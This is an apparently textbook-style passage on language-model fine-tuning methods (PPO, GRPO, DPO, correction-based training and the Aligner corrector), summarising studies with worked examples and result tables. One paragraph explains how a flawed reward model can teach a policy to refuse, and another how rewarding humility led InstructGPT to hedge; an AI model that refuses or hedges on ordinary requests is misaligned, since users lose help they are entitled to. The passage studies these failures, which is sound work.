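Clipping limits how far the policy can move from where it was at the start of each round, so small changes can still add up. If each round could raise a token's probability by a fifth, fewer than forty rounds would take it from 0.001 to almost 1, and InstructGPT's training had 500 rounds. Only the KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from its starting point.

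Schulman and colleagues first tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82, while a KL penalty on each update averaged 0.74 at best. With no limit on the updates, the average was −0.39, because one task scored far below a random policy. The policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the ranking may not hold for language models.

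### What GRPO removes and adds

The critic is the most awkward of the four models. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to make a prediction at every token although the reward model supplies a score only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

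$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If one of five answers gives the right dose, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answer gets an advantage of 2 and each wrong one gets −0.5. The group average replaces the critic's estimate of the expected reward, but only for the answer as a whole, so every token in the right answer gets the same advantage of 2.

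*DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant that recovers some of the lost detail by using a different kind of reward model to score each step of the reasoning. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. This requires a reward model that can score incomplete solutions.

GRPO removes the critic but needs more samples. If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If the policy answers a prompt correctly one time in five, a group of five answers will contain no correct answer about a third of the time. With 64 answers, the number DeepSeek used, the chance is below one in a million. Lambert notes that developers often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with PPO because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

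If a reward model scores five nearly identical answers between 0.50 and 0.51, GRPO gives those differences as much weight as differences between 0 and 1, because it divides by the standard deviation. The policy then trains mostly on noise if the small differences come mostly from noise in the reward model.

GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, which keeps the advantage calculation simpler. For each token, it estimates the divergence as u − log u − 1, where u is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. This estimate has the same average as the log ratio in PPO but is never negative for any individual token.

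GRPO's formula keeps the clip, but it isn't always active. DeepSeek updated the policy only once per batch in its mathematics runs, so ρ was always 1 and the clip had no effect. This reduced the method to a plain policy gradient with a group average as its baseline.

DeepSeek later used GRPO for a general-purpose model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this brought the model closer to human preferences and raised benchmark scores, especially where there was little data for SFT. For questions with a checkable answer, developers can drop the reward model too, which leaves only the policy and the reference model. In the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, a program gives 1 to an answer that matches the known solution and 0 to any other. This is no longer RLHF, because humans don't judge the answers,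 and the program can't measure qualities such as whether an email sounds polite.

### InstructGPT's recipe and results

InstructGPT, whose three-stage recipe others copied, started from GPT-3, and about 40 contractors supplied the human data.

| Stage | Prompts | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | A written answer to each |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine answers to each |
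| PPO | about 31,000 | Nothing |

The contractors wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts for the first stage, while all the PPO prompts came from OpenAI's customers. PPO ran for 256,000 answers, so each prompt came up about eight times.

To test the result, labellers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI hadn't trained on. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to an SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time, give or take 2 points, and to GPT-3 without fine-tuning 85% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model hadn't just learned the preferences of the people who trained it.

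The 73.4% is good evidence that adding comparisons and PPO improves on SFT alone, but weaker evidence about how RLHF compares with supervised correction. The SFT model learned from answers that people wrote from scratch, without anyone correcting the model's own mistakes. InstructGPT learned from written answers too, but also from rankings for 33,000 prompts. A fair comparison would have spent the same number of labelling hours on corrections.

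The SFT baseline was nonetheless strong. OpenAI trained it for 16 passes over the data, because people's ratings kept improving long after the loss on held-out answers had begun to rise. It also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. The SFT baseline's training set was much smaller but closer to what customers asked for, and labellers preferred the baseline to the FLAN model about 70% of the time and to the T0 model about 73% of the time.

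Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the reward. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests this happened because OpenAI had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model may have learned to give hedging higher scores in general.

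Answers were best with the KL penalty's coefficient β around 0.01 or 0.02, and poor with β at 0 or 2. In the formula for π*, a lead of 1 in reward multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵⁰ when β is 0.02. Training almost certainly ended long before the policy reached that point, so the length of the run must also have limited the drift.

PPO also made the model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β a hundredfold, to 2, didn't restore the lost skills and greatly reduced the reward. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates worked better and had little effect on labellers' preferences, but some losses remained. The final InstructGPT models used this mixture.

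### The largest gain a KL budget allows

InstructGPT's results don't show how close PPO came to the best policy at the same distance from the reference model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a study from Apple, worked out what that best policy gains:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\bigr]$$

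The two-answer example at β = 1 fits this. The average reward rises from 0.20 to 0.40, and the two divergences, 0.11 and 0.10, add up to that gain apart from rounding. No other policy can get more reward at the same KL distance. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain is σ√(2 KL), so doubling the gain takes four times the KL distance.

Developers can also estimate the limit before training. They sample answers from the reference model, score them, and reweight each by e^(r/β), as in the formula for π*. About 1,000 answers per prompt were enough to estimate most of the curve.

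Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this limit with PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-N sampling on two tasks. They used the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr for writing safe replies to prompts that invite harmful ones, and the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia for summarising Reddit posts. The table gives the largest reward gain from any setting they tried, within the range of KL distances that the limit covers.

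| | Safety | Share of the limit | Summaries | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.76 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.72 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.12 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.08 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.69 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

Best-of-N stayed close to the limit along the whole curve, while the three training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, stayed well below it. The order among the three is less certain. The best PPO runs on summaries were noisy. When the researchers repeated PPO and GRPO with five random seeds and measured the area under each curve, PPO did better on both tasks. DPO was also at a disadvantage because it learned from preference pairs and never used the reward model that scored it.

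The result makes best-of-N the baseline that other methods need to outperform when a developer can generate several samples per question. It doesn't replace training, because reaching the far end of the curve took almost 10,000 samples for every question, each scored by the reward model, while a trained policy needs only one sample. Best-of-N needs so many because the KL distance grows only with the logarithm of N. Developers can also combine the two by using best-of-N to pick answers and then fine-tuning on them.

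The gap doesn't prove that reinforcement learning has to fall short, either. The limit applies to every algorithm, and a better algorithm could get closer to it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried 13 to 18 settings of each training method on each task, with small models. They suggest that training may have used too few fresh samples per prompt or the reward may have been scaled wrongly, but they don't identify the cause.

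More importantly, the limit concerns the reward model's score, which can differ from true quality. The same study shows that the harm from a given error in the reward grows exponentially as β shrinks. It also shows how such an error can survive perfect training. If annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals, adding 10 to the score of every refusal leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, because the extra points cancel within each pair. The reward model still looks flawless on its own data, but the policy learns to refuse, and it would learn this faster with an algorithm that came closer to the limit.

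The KL budget is also a proxy. Researchers treat a small KL distance as a sign that the model has kept its general abilities, but InstructGPT gives reason to doubt this, because a much stronger KL penalty failed to restore the test scores it had lost. Two policies can have the same reward and the same KL distance even if one has changed its tone and the other has lost some of its ability in French.

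## Fine-tuning a model on corrected answers

Supervised correction requires a better version of the model's answer and a loss function for updating the model's weights from it. It does not require a score from a reward model.

### Where corrections come from

Corrections can come from hired annotators, from other models, or from the people who use the model. For example, a developer can instruct annotators to fix only the false statements and leave the style alone. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta used human revisions when it built Llama 3.1, a family of open models.

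Using models to correct answers is cheaper than using people. A stronger model can revise a weaker one's answers, or a model can revise its own, either to address a critique or to fit a written list of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Any mistakes the revising model makes end up in the training data.

Users already correct drafts in the ordinary course of using a model. Someone who asks a writing assistant for an email will often fix the draft before sending it, and a doctor has to check an AI-written note before signing it. Misra and colleagues argue that these edits should be reasonably good because users need the text for their own purposes. But users may stop editing once a draft is good enough for them, and their edits may rely on knowledge that isn't in the model's prompt.

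### Training on the correction alone

The simplest way to use a correction is to discard the flawed answer and apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the prompt and the correction. The loss is calculated the same way as for any other target answer, so it doesn't reflect which words the pharmacist changed.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of this method that starts from written feedback. Annotators read 5,000 machine-written summaries of Reddit posts and described the most important shortcoming of each in their own words. The model that had written the summaries, an instruction-tuned GPT-3, then used the feedback to write five new versions of each. The researchers asked the same model whether each version was an improvement and kept the one with the highest probability of "yes". They then used SFT to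 train the original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to produce the chosen version from the post alone.

The annotators had also written their own summaries of the same posts, so Scheurer and colleagues could compare several kinds of training target. Human evaluators ranked the resulting models' summaries of 698 other posts against human-written ones.

| Training targets | How often evaluators preferred the model's summary to the human one |
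|---|---|
| Summaries revised after feedback | 31.3% |
| Summaries written by people | 28.9% |
| The original summaries, unrevised | 27.3% |
| None (the instruction-tuned model itself) | 22.5% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the advantage of training on revised rather than human-written summaries could be chance. It is still surprising that training on the human-written summaries didn't give clearly better results, because evaluators rated them above the revised ones in a direct comparison. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 could imitate the revised summaries more closely. Its loss on them was lower even before training, presumably because a similar model had written them.

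Feedback improved the revisions, but less than one might expect. When the model revised a summary without feedback, evaluators preferred the new version 59.4% of the time. With feedback, the figure was 63.9%, and choosing the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. The chosen revisions fixed the annotator's main complaint only 57.4% of the time.

The researchers also trained a reward model on comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries. Using this method with the instruction-tuned model beat every fine-tuned model. In a separate evaluation, they used it with the model that had learned from revisions, and evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human ones 50.8% of the time. Models therefore seem to learn partly different things from comparisons and corrections.

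Only the largest models could use feedback. In a simpler test, which asked models to delete certain offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the version with 6.7 billion did so 8.2% of the time. These models are now old, but the test illustrates that the method generally requires the revising model to understand the feedback.

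### Training on the original and the correction

SFT makes no use of the flawed answer, although that answer shows exactly what the model should stop writing. DPO uses both. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived its loss from the objective of RLHF. Let f(y) be an answer's probability under a policy divided by its probability under the reference model. For the best policy, this ratio, f*(y), equals e^(r/β)/Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

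$$r(x,y) = \beta \log f^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z, which nobody can compute, cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\bigl(\beta \log f^*(y_w) - \beta \log f^*(y_l)\bigr)$$

The best policy is still unknown. DPO puts the policy it is training in its place, with the ratio f_θ, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

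$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log f_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log f_\theta(y_l)\bigr)$$

This is the reward model's loss, but with an answer's score replaced by β log f_θ(y), which Rafailov and colleagues call its implicit reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, scores of this form can represent every reward function, apart from shifts that affect all the answers to a prompt equally and so leave the best policy unchanged.

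Suppose the earlier paracetamol question has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the corrected answer a probability of 0.2 and the flawed one 0.8, and β is 1.

| Probability of the corrected answer | Difference in implicit reward | Predicted chance that someone prefers it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (before training) | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | 0.98 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 2.77 | 94% | 0.06 |
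| 0.99 | 5.98 | 99.7% | 0.003 |

In the second row, for example, the corrected answer's probability has doubled, so its implicit reward is log 2, or 0.69. The flawed answer's probability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, so its implicit reward is log 0.75, or −0.29. The difference between the two rewards is 0.98.

If 73 out of 100 people preferred the corrected answer, their labels would balance in that row, where the corrected answer has a probability of about 0.40. RLHF with β = 1 gives the same result, because a 73% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 1.0.

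Corrections upset this balance because the edited text always counts as the winner. Since no label favors the original, the loss for the pair keeps falling as the corrected answer's probability approaches 1. β still affects how quickly the gradient shrinks, but it no longer determines where training should stop, so the developer has to decide.

DPO and SFT also change token scores differently. At the dose, SFT on the correction raises the raw score of "4" and lowers that of every other token. DPO pushes the score of "4" up and that of "8" down equally, with no direct effect on other tokens. The words before the dose are identical in the two answers, so their effects cancel in DPO. The effects of the words after it cancel only partly, because the model predicts them from a different context in each answer.

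### How DPO can make the correction less likely

The DPO loss can fall even when the corrected answer becomes less probable, as long as the flawed answer loses probability faster. Both can lose probability because the model can shift it to other answers.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show how it happens. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the token's raw score measures how well that list matches the hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state towards the list for the preferred token and away from the list for the rejected one. When the two lists are similar, most of this movement cancels, and the remaining movement can raise the score of an unrelated token or even one with the opposite meaning.

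In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. They used DPO to train OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose the most. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports that the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers dropped sharply after DPO, and names the similarity between the two answers in each pair as an important cause.

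This result is worrying for corrections, which usually resemble the original answers, but the similarity that matters is in the model's hidden states. Razin and colleagues built a measure of this similarity that identified the pairs responsible for displacement, while measures based on shared tokens did not. Removing the pairs that scored high on their measure prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term to keep the preferred answer probable. A light edit therefore doesn't necessarily cause displacement, but developers who use DPO on corrections have good reason to check that the corrections become more likely.

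### How much of the answer to change

Light edits also help isolate what makes one answer better than another. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) divide the difference between a better and a worse answer into three parts: the quality people care about, incidental features that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. When annotators compare two independently written answers, all three are mixed together, so a model may learn the incidental features and needs more data to overcome the random variation. If annotators change only the false phrases, the remaining difference is almost entirely in the quality people care about.

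Yu and colleagues used corrected answers to train Muffin, a model that describes images. Such models often mention objects that aren't in the picture. Annotators corrected about 1,400 of Muffin's answers, changing an average of 2.65 segments in each, and the corrected answers averaged 64 words. The training used a variant of DPO that gave each corrected token five times the weight of an unchanged one.

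On a test of 146 questions, human annotators found invented objects in 33.6% of the original model's answers and 21.9% of the trained model's. The share of answers with any error, including wrong positions and numbers, fell from 74.7% to 55.5%.

About half of the improvement in the overall rate came from a step other than the corrections. Yu and colleagues had also fine-tuned the model on a public set of questions about images with human-written answers, and that alone lowered the rate to 65.1%, though it did not reduce invented objects. Giving extra weight to corrected tokens made little difference. Ordinary DPO reached 57.5%, and its 2-point gap from the weighted version is about three answers out of 146. Ordinary DPO worked well here on lightly edited pairs, despite the risk of displacement.

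To compare corrections with rankings, the researchers repeated the training with 2,200 human comparisons from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. Training on 200 corrections gave about the same error rate as training on those comparisons. These figures are numbers of examples, not hours of work, and fixing every false phrase in a description probably takes longer than choosing the better of two descriptions.

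D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argued for small changes, using models instead of annotators. They took 32,000 prompts, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer them, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to improve each answer while changing as little as possible. For comparison, they built sets of ordinary preference pairs, in which GPT-4 Turbo or another judge picked the better of two existing answers. They trained Llama on each set with DPO and with their own alternative, APO-zero, whose loss explicitly raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the other's.

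The table shows the gain in percentage points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The untrained model scored about 41% on both.

| Training pairs | DPO, June / August version | APO-zero, June / August version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and a revision of it | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 |
| Two of Llama's answers, ranked | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 |
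| Two answers from other models, ranked | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 |

The study's main result, a 7.65-point gain, closes 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo, but it depended on the loss. With DPO, the same revisions gained only 0.55 points on the June version of the benchmark, less than ranked pairs did. On the August version, revisions led ranked pairs by only 0.6 points even with APO-zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also reported only the best of 18 checkpoints in each run and chose it by its score on the benchmark itself, which inflates every method's score.

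The revisions differed from the originals by 1,108 characters on average, only 12% less than the difference between two independent answers by Llama. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected a miscount of the Parisian restaurants in a table but also added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital".

A fourth set of pairs gives better evidence that the revising itself mattered. In these pairs, the preferred answer was one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch, and the rejected answer was Llama's. The preferred answers again came from the stronger model, but they were not based on what Llama had written. DPO on these pairs lowered Llama's score by 5.00 points on the June version and 3.10 on the August one. With SFT on the preferred answers alone, the order reversed, and Llama gained more from GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers (2.45 and 5.05 points) than from its revisions (0.65 and 2.70).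 Keeping a correction close to the original therefore seems to help mainly when training contrasts the two, which SFT does not do.

Later studies have pursued the same idea. *DCRM* (2025) proposes scoring each preference pair by the difference in quality between its two answers divided by the total difference between them. It measures the total difference by edit distance and by how differently the reference model rates the answers, and hypothesizes that pairs with a high ratio make training more effective. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026), another study of models that describe images, applies the argument to GRPO. Invented details are often a small part of an otherwise accurate answer, so a single reward for the whole answer is a poor way to remove them.

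### Thorough and partial editors

Annotators who follow instructions can correct every mistake, but users may fix only some of them. Misra and colleagues analyzed how this affects SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning aimed at reducing edit distance. For each method, they proved how much data is enough to bring the model close to the policy that needs the least editing, after accounting for a KL penalty.

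The proofs for SFT and DPO assume that users are more likely to turn a worse text into a better one than the reverse, in proportion to how much more often the ideal policy would write the better one. They also assume that a user has at least a probability γ of turning any draft directly into the best text. Editing therefore shrinks the distance between what the model writes and what the ideal policy would write to at most 1 − γ times its original size. If the distance starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, thorough editors with a γ of 0.9 reduce it to at most 0.05, while partial editors with a γ of 0.2 may leave as much as 0.4.

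With enough data, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) learns to imitate the edited text, including any flaws users left in. Its guarantee therefore includes an error that more data doesn't remove and that is larger when users edit less thoroughly.

DPO's guarantee has no such floor, because a partial edit still improves on the draft and DPO learns from the direction of the change. How much data it needs depends on coverage, meaning how well the drafts and edits represent the answers the trained model might give.

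Reinforcement learning first fits a cost function that predicts how much editing a text will need, then trains the policy to reduce the predicted editing. Its guarantee also has no error term that remains however much data is collected, and it makes no assumption about how users choose their edits. The amount of data needed grows with the complexity of the cost function and with the rarity of good answers in the original model's output. If the ideal policy always gives an answer that the original model writes one time in a hundred, the rarity factor is 100.

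Misra and colleagues conclude from these results that SFT is best when the leftover error is smaller than the error a developer will accept. DPO can need much less data than SFT or reinforcement learning when coverage is good. Reinforcement learning should need the least data when users edit only partially and coverage for DPO is poor, as long as the original model already writes good answers fairly often and the cost follows a simple rule. The proofs give amounts of data that are sufficient, but a method may need far less in practice, so they don't prove this ranking, which is only a guide.

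Misra and colleagues tested SFT and DPO but analysed reinforcement learning without testing it. Their version of reinforcement learning guards against errors in the predicted cost by assuming that each text has the highest cost consistent with the data, which is impractical to compute.

In the tests, Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and a larger model, Qwen3 32B, played a user whose hidden preferences, such as "second person narrative" or "brief", depended on the kind of source text. A thorough editor applied all of the preferences to every draft, and a partial editor applied a random selection. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of editor and trained a model on each set. They then had a thorough editor correct 200 new drafts. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. This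 ratio can exceed 1 because editors may add more words than the draft contains.

| Method | Summaries, thorough editor in training | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
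| Automatic choice among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked better when the model learned from thorough editors than from editors who made only partial corrections. On summaries, SFT reduced the editing needed by over two-fifths with thorough editors, and by almost nothing with partial ones. On emails, thorough editors also gave better results, but the difference was small.

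DPO's results are harder to explain. It did better than SFT with partial editors, as expected, and its results on emails were the same for both kinds of editor. But after learning from thorough edits of summaries, it produced drafts that needed more editing than the untrained model's, which the theory doesn't explain. Misra and colleagues found that models trained with DPO, alone or together with SFT, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. They cut off the repetitions for all the methods before measuring. They didn't test whether likelihood displacement was part of the cause, but it might be, since adding the SFT loss, which directly raises the probability of the edited text, reduced the measured amount of editing on summaries from 1.08 to 0.21.

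The combined loss was by far the best method for summaries, but for emails it did no better than DPO alone, and clearly worse when the edits were partial. The last row of the table shows a system that avoids choosing in advance by trying all three trained models on real requests and increasingly using the one whose outputs need the least editing. This system was never the best method, but in its worst case it fell short of the best by less than any other method did, narrowly beating the combined loss.

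Most of these patterns held when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user at test time. But DPO's advantage over SFT with partial editors disappeared for summaries, where the costs were 0.78 and 0.77. Both simulated users worked from a list of preferences, which real users don't do. The finding about SFT has the best support, because the theory predicts it and it appeared with both simulated users.

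### Edits the model had no way to make

Misra's thorough editor knows what the user wants, but has no facts about the subject that the model lacks. Doctors who correct a model's notes often have such facts. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 anonymised notes from a commercial AI scribe, which drafts a record of a medical visit for the clinician to check. The notes came from more than 50 specialties in the United States between 2023 and 2026. They wanted to know how often clinicians had added something that the model's input didn't support, such as a recent laboratory result.

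They estimate that this happened in over 45% of the notes. A language model flagged 57% of them as containing at least one such edit. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 notes and confirmed the problem in 80% of them, and 80% of 57% is 45.6%. With a sample of 20, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to just over half. It could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that the notes the model didn't flag contained no such edits. Even a third would be a serious problem for anyone planning to train on such edits.

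A correct edit can still be a bad training target. If a clinician adds a potassium level from a test the model had no access to, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write that number from a prompt that doesn't contain it. The model can learn from this that notes of this kind include a potassium level, but it can't learn the right number for the next patient, so it makes one up.

Jeong and colleagues used the real notes to work out what kinds of edits clinicians make, but they couldn't release the notes and didn't train any models on them. They then built a semi-synthetic dataset from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. Three small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, read a patient's records and drafted a summary of the hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written, first in content and then in style. The edits are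 artificial, but the added facts come from real clinicians. Nurse practitioners reviewed a random sample of 25 edits and found all of them reasonable.

Supervised fine-tuning on the edited summaries made the models better at covering what clinicians consider important. Gemma-3-4B's score for matching the medical terms in the clinician's version rose from 0.23 to 0.36, and the other two models also improved. But all three models made more claims that the patient's records didn't support. Their accuracy scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma.

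To fix this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 split each revision into single edits and check each one against the patient's records. They then undid the unsupported edits and trained on what was left. The models kept much of the improvement in coverage with little or no loss of accuracy, even though they wrote longer summaries, which have more room for mistakes. Qwen's average length rose from 109 to 220 words. When the researchers removed only some of the unsupported edits, accuracy rose steadily with the share removed, and coverage hardly changed.

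Nurse practitioners also compared summaries from the trained and untrained models for ten hospital stays. In eight, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported by the records than the one from the model trained on raw edits. When the model had trained on filtered edits, they judged its summary at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine.

Jeong and colleagues also tried removing edits that seemed to reflect one clinician's personal style, but this worked less well. The models covered less of what clinicians had considered important, and the nurse practitioners rated the summaries at least as well supported as the untrained model's in only six cases of ten. GPT-5.5 may have removed the wrong edits. It agreed with the experts on whether an edit was personal for 13 of 25 edits, about what guessing would achieve, but it agreed with clinicians on whether the records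 supported an edit 78% of the time for Gemma's drafts.

The records in MIMIC-III are incomplete, so some edits may look unsupported only because a note is missing. The study tested only SFT, but DPO would probably face the same problem, since the unsupported facts are in the text it treats as preferred. The filter also depended on a model far stronger than the ones being trained. The main findings largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering, but it is also a leading model. A developer who wants to improve the strongest model available from its users' edits would have to rely on that model, or on people, to tell which edits it could have made itself.

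## A separate model that rewrites answers

A separate corrector repairs the answers of another model, known as the upstream model. It leaves the upstream model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on corrections would alter it, so a corrector works even for closed models that outsiders can reach only through an API.

The main example is Aligner, which Ji, Chen and colleagues at Peking University introduced in *Aligner*, a paper for the NeurIPS conference in 2024.

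### How Aligner learns to correct

Aligner learns from triples of a question, an original answer and a correction. Ji and colleagues took 27,000 questions from public datasets and had eight open models answer them. These models came from the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 families and had 7 to 33 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote over half of the corrections, human annotators wrote about a third, and Llama 2 70B wrote the rest. Filtering left 50,000 triples.

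GPT-4 and Llama 2 had instructions to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible, add no outside information, and leave harmless answers unchanged. The annotators wrote a harmless answer first, then used it to write a correction that was also helpful.

The corrector is an ordinary language model, either Gemma 2B or Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Its prompt contains the question, the original answer and a request to make the answer more helpful and harmless. Training uses the usual supervised fine-tuning loss, with the corrected answer as the target.

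Before training on corrections, the corrector goes through a warm-up in which it learns to copy the original answer. In the paracetamol example, a corrector that copies well already gives high probabilities to the eleven words that stay the same, so nearly all of the later training signal comes from the change from "8" to "4". Ji and colleagues tried warm-ups on 2% to 50% of the data and found that they improved the final corrector, although the best amount was hard to determine.

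The researchers also looked for the part of a trained corrector that determines how much it changes an answer. They compared its internal activations on corrected text and on copied text, and extracted the main direction in which the two differed. Adding this direction to the activations made the corrector rewrite more, and subtracting it made the corrector copy more. The amount of rewriting, measured by edit distance, changed almost linearly with the strength of the intervention. During the first 20 generated tokens, copying and correcting differed mainly in the early layers, which suggests that those layers determine how much to change and the later layers make the changes.

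### The bound behind the loss

The combined system can arrive at a correction y_c from many different drafts. If π is the upstream model and μ is the corrector, the probability of y_c is a sum over every draft y_k that the upstream model might write:

$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_k \mu(y_c \mid y_k, x)\,\pi(y_k \mid x) \;\ge\; \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)\,\pi(y_o \mid x)$$

The inequality holds because none of the terms is negative and the right-hand side keeps only one of them, the term for the original answer y_o. Taking negative logarithms reverses it:

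$$-\log \pi'(y_c \mid x) \;\le\; -\log \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x) \;-\; \log \pi(y_o \mid x)$$

The left-hand side is the SFT loss of the whole system. The last term doesn't depend on the corrector's weights, so training only needs to minimise −log μ(y_c | y_o, x). This lowers an upper bound on the system's SFT loss without requiring the upstream model's probabilities.

Suppose the upstream model gives the wrong dose of paracetamol with probability 0.8 and the right dose with probability 0.2. The corrector fixes the wrong answer 90% of the time and always copies the right one. The system then gives the right answer with probability 0.72 + 0.2 = 0.92, for a log loss of 0.08. The bound includes only the 0.72 from corrected wrong answers, so its value is 0.33.

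The bound is much looser for real answers, because any particular draft is extremely improbable. If a draft has 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.5 each, its overall probability is about 10⁻³⁰, and the last term adds 69 to the bound. Even a perfect corrector, which turns every possible draft into the right answer, would have a bound of 69 when its true loss is 0.

A constant gap wouldn't matter for training, but the low probability of each draft matters. Learning to fix one draft can raise the system's chance of giving the right answer by at most that draft's probability. Aligner learned from drafts by small open models, and GPT-4 would almost never write those drafts word for word. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect Aligner to improve GPT-4's answers. Any improvement depends on the corrector generalising to drafts it never trained on, and only experiments can show whether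 it does.

### One corrector, eleven upstream models

Ji and colleagues used the same corrector to rewrite answers from eleven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Far stronger models have since replaced all eleven. GPT-4 compared each corrected answer with the original, and human annotators checked its comparisons.

Most of the results are net win rates, meaning wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons including draws. A net win rate of 20% could come from 55 wins, 35 losses and 10 draws. The table gives percentages for the 7-billion-parameter corrector. Helpfulness and harmlessness are averages over two sets of 700 questions, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, which test how models handle harmful requests. The last column is the change on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

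| Upstream model | Empathy | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27.7 | 6.2 | 17.5 | 26.9 | −1.2 |
| Claude 2 | 90.4 | 10.4 | 63.9 | 36.2 | 2.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | 99.4 | 78.7 | 36.6 | 58.9 | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 95.0 | 70.1 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| Average of all eleven | 82.5 | 55.2 | 21.9 | 23.8 | 4.0 |

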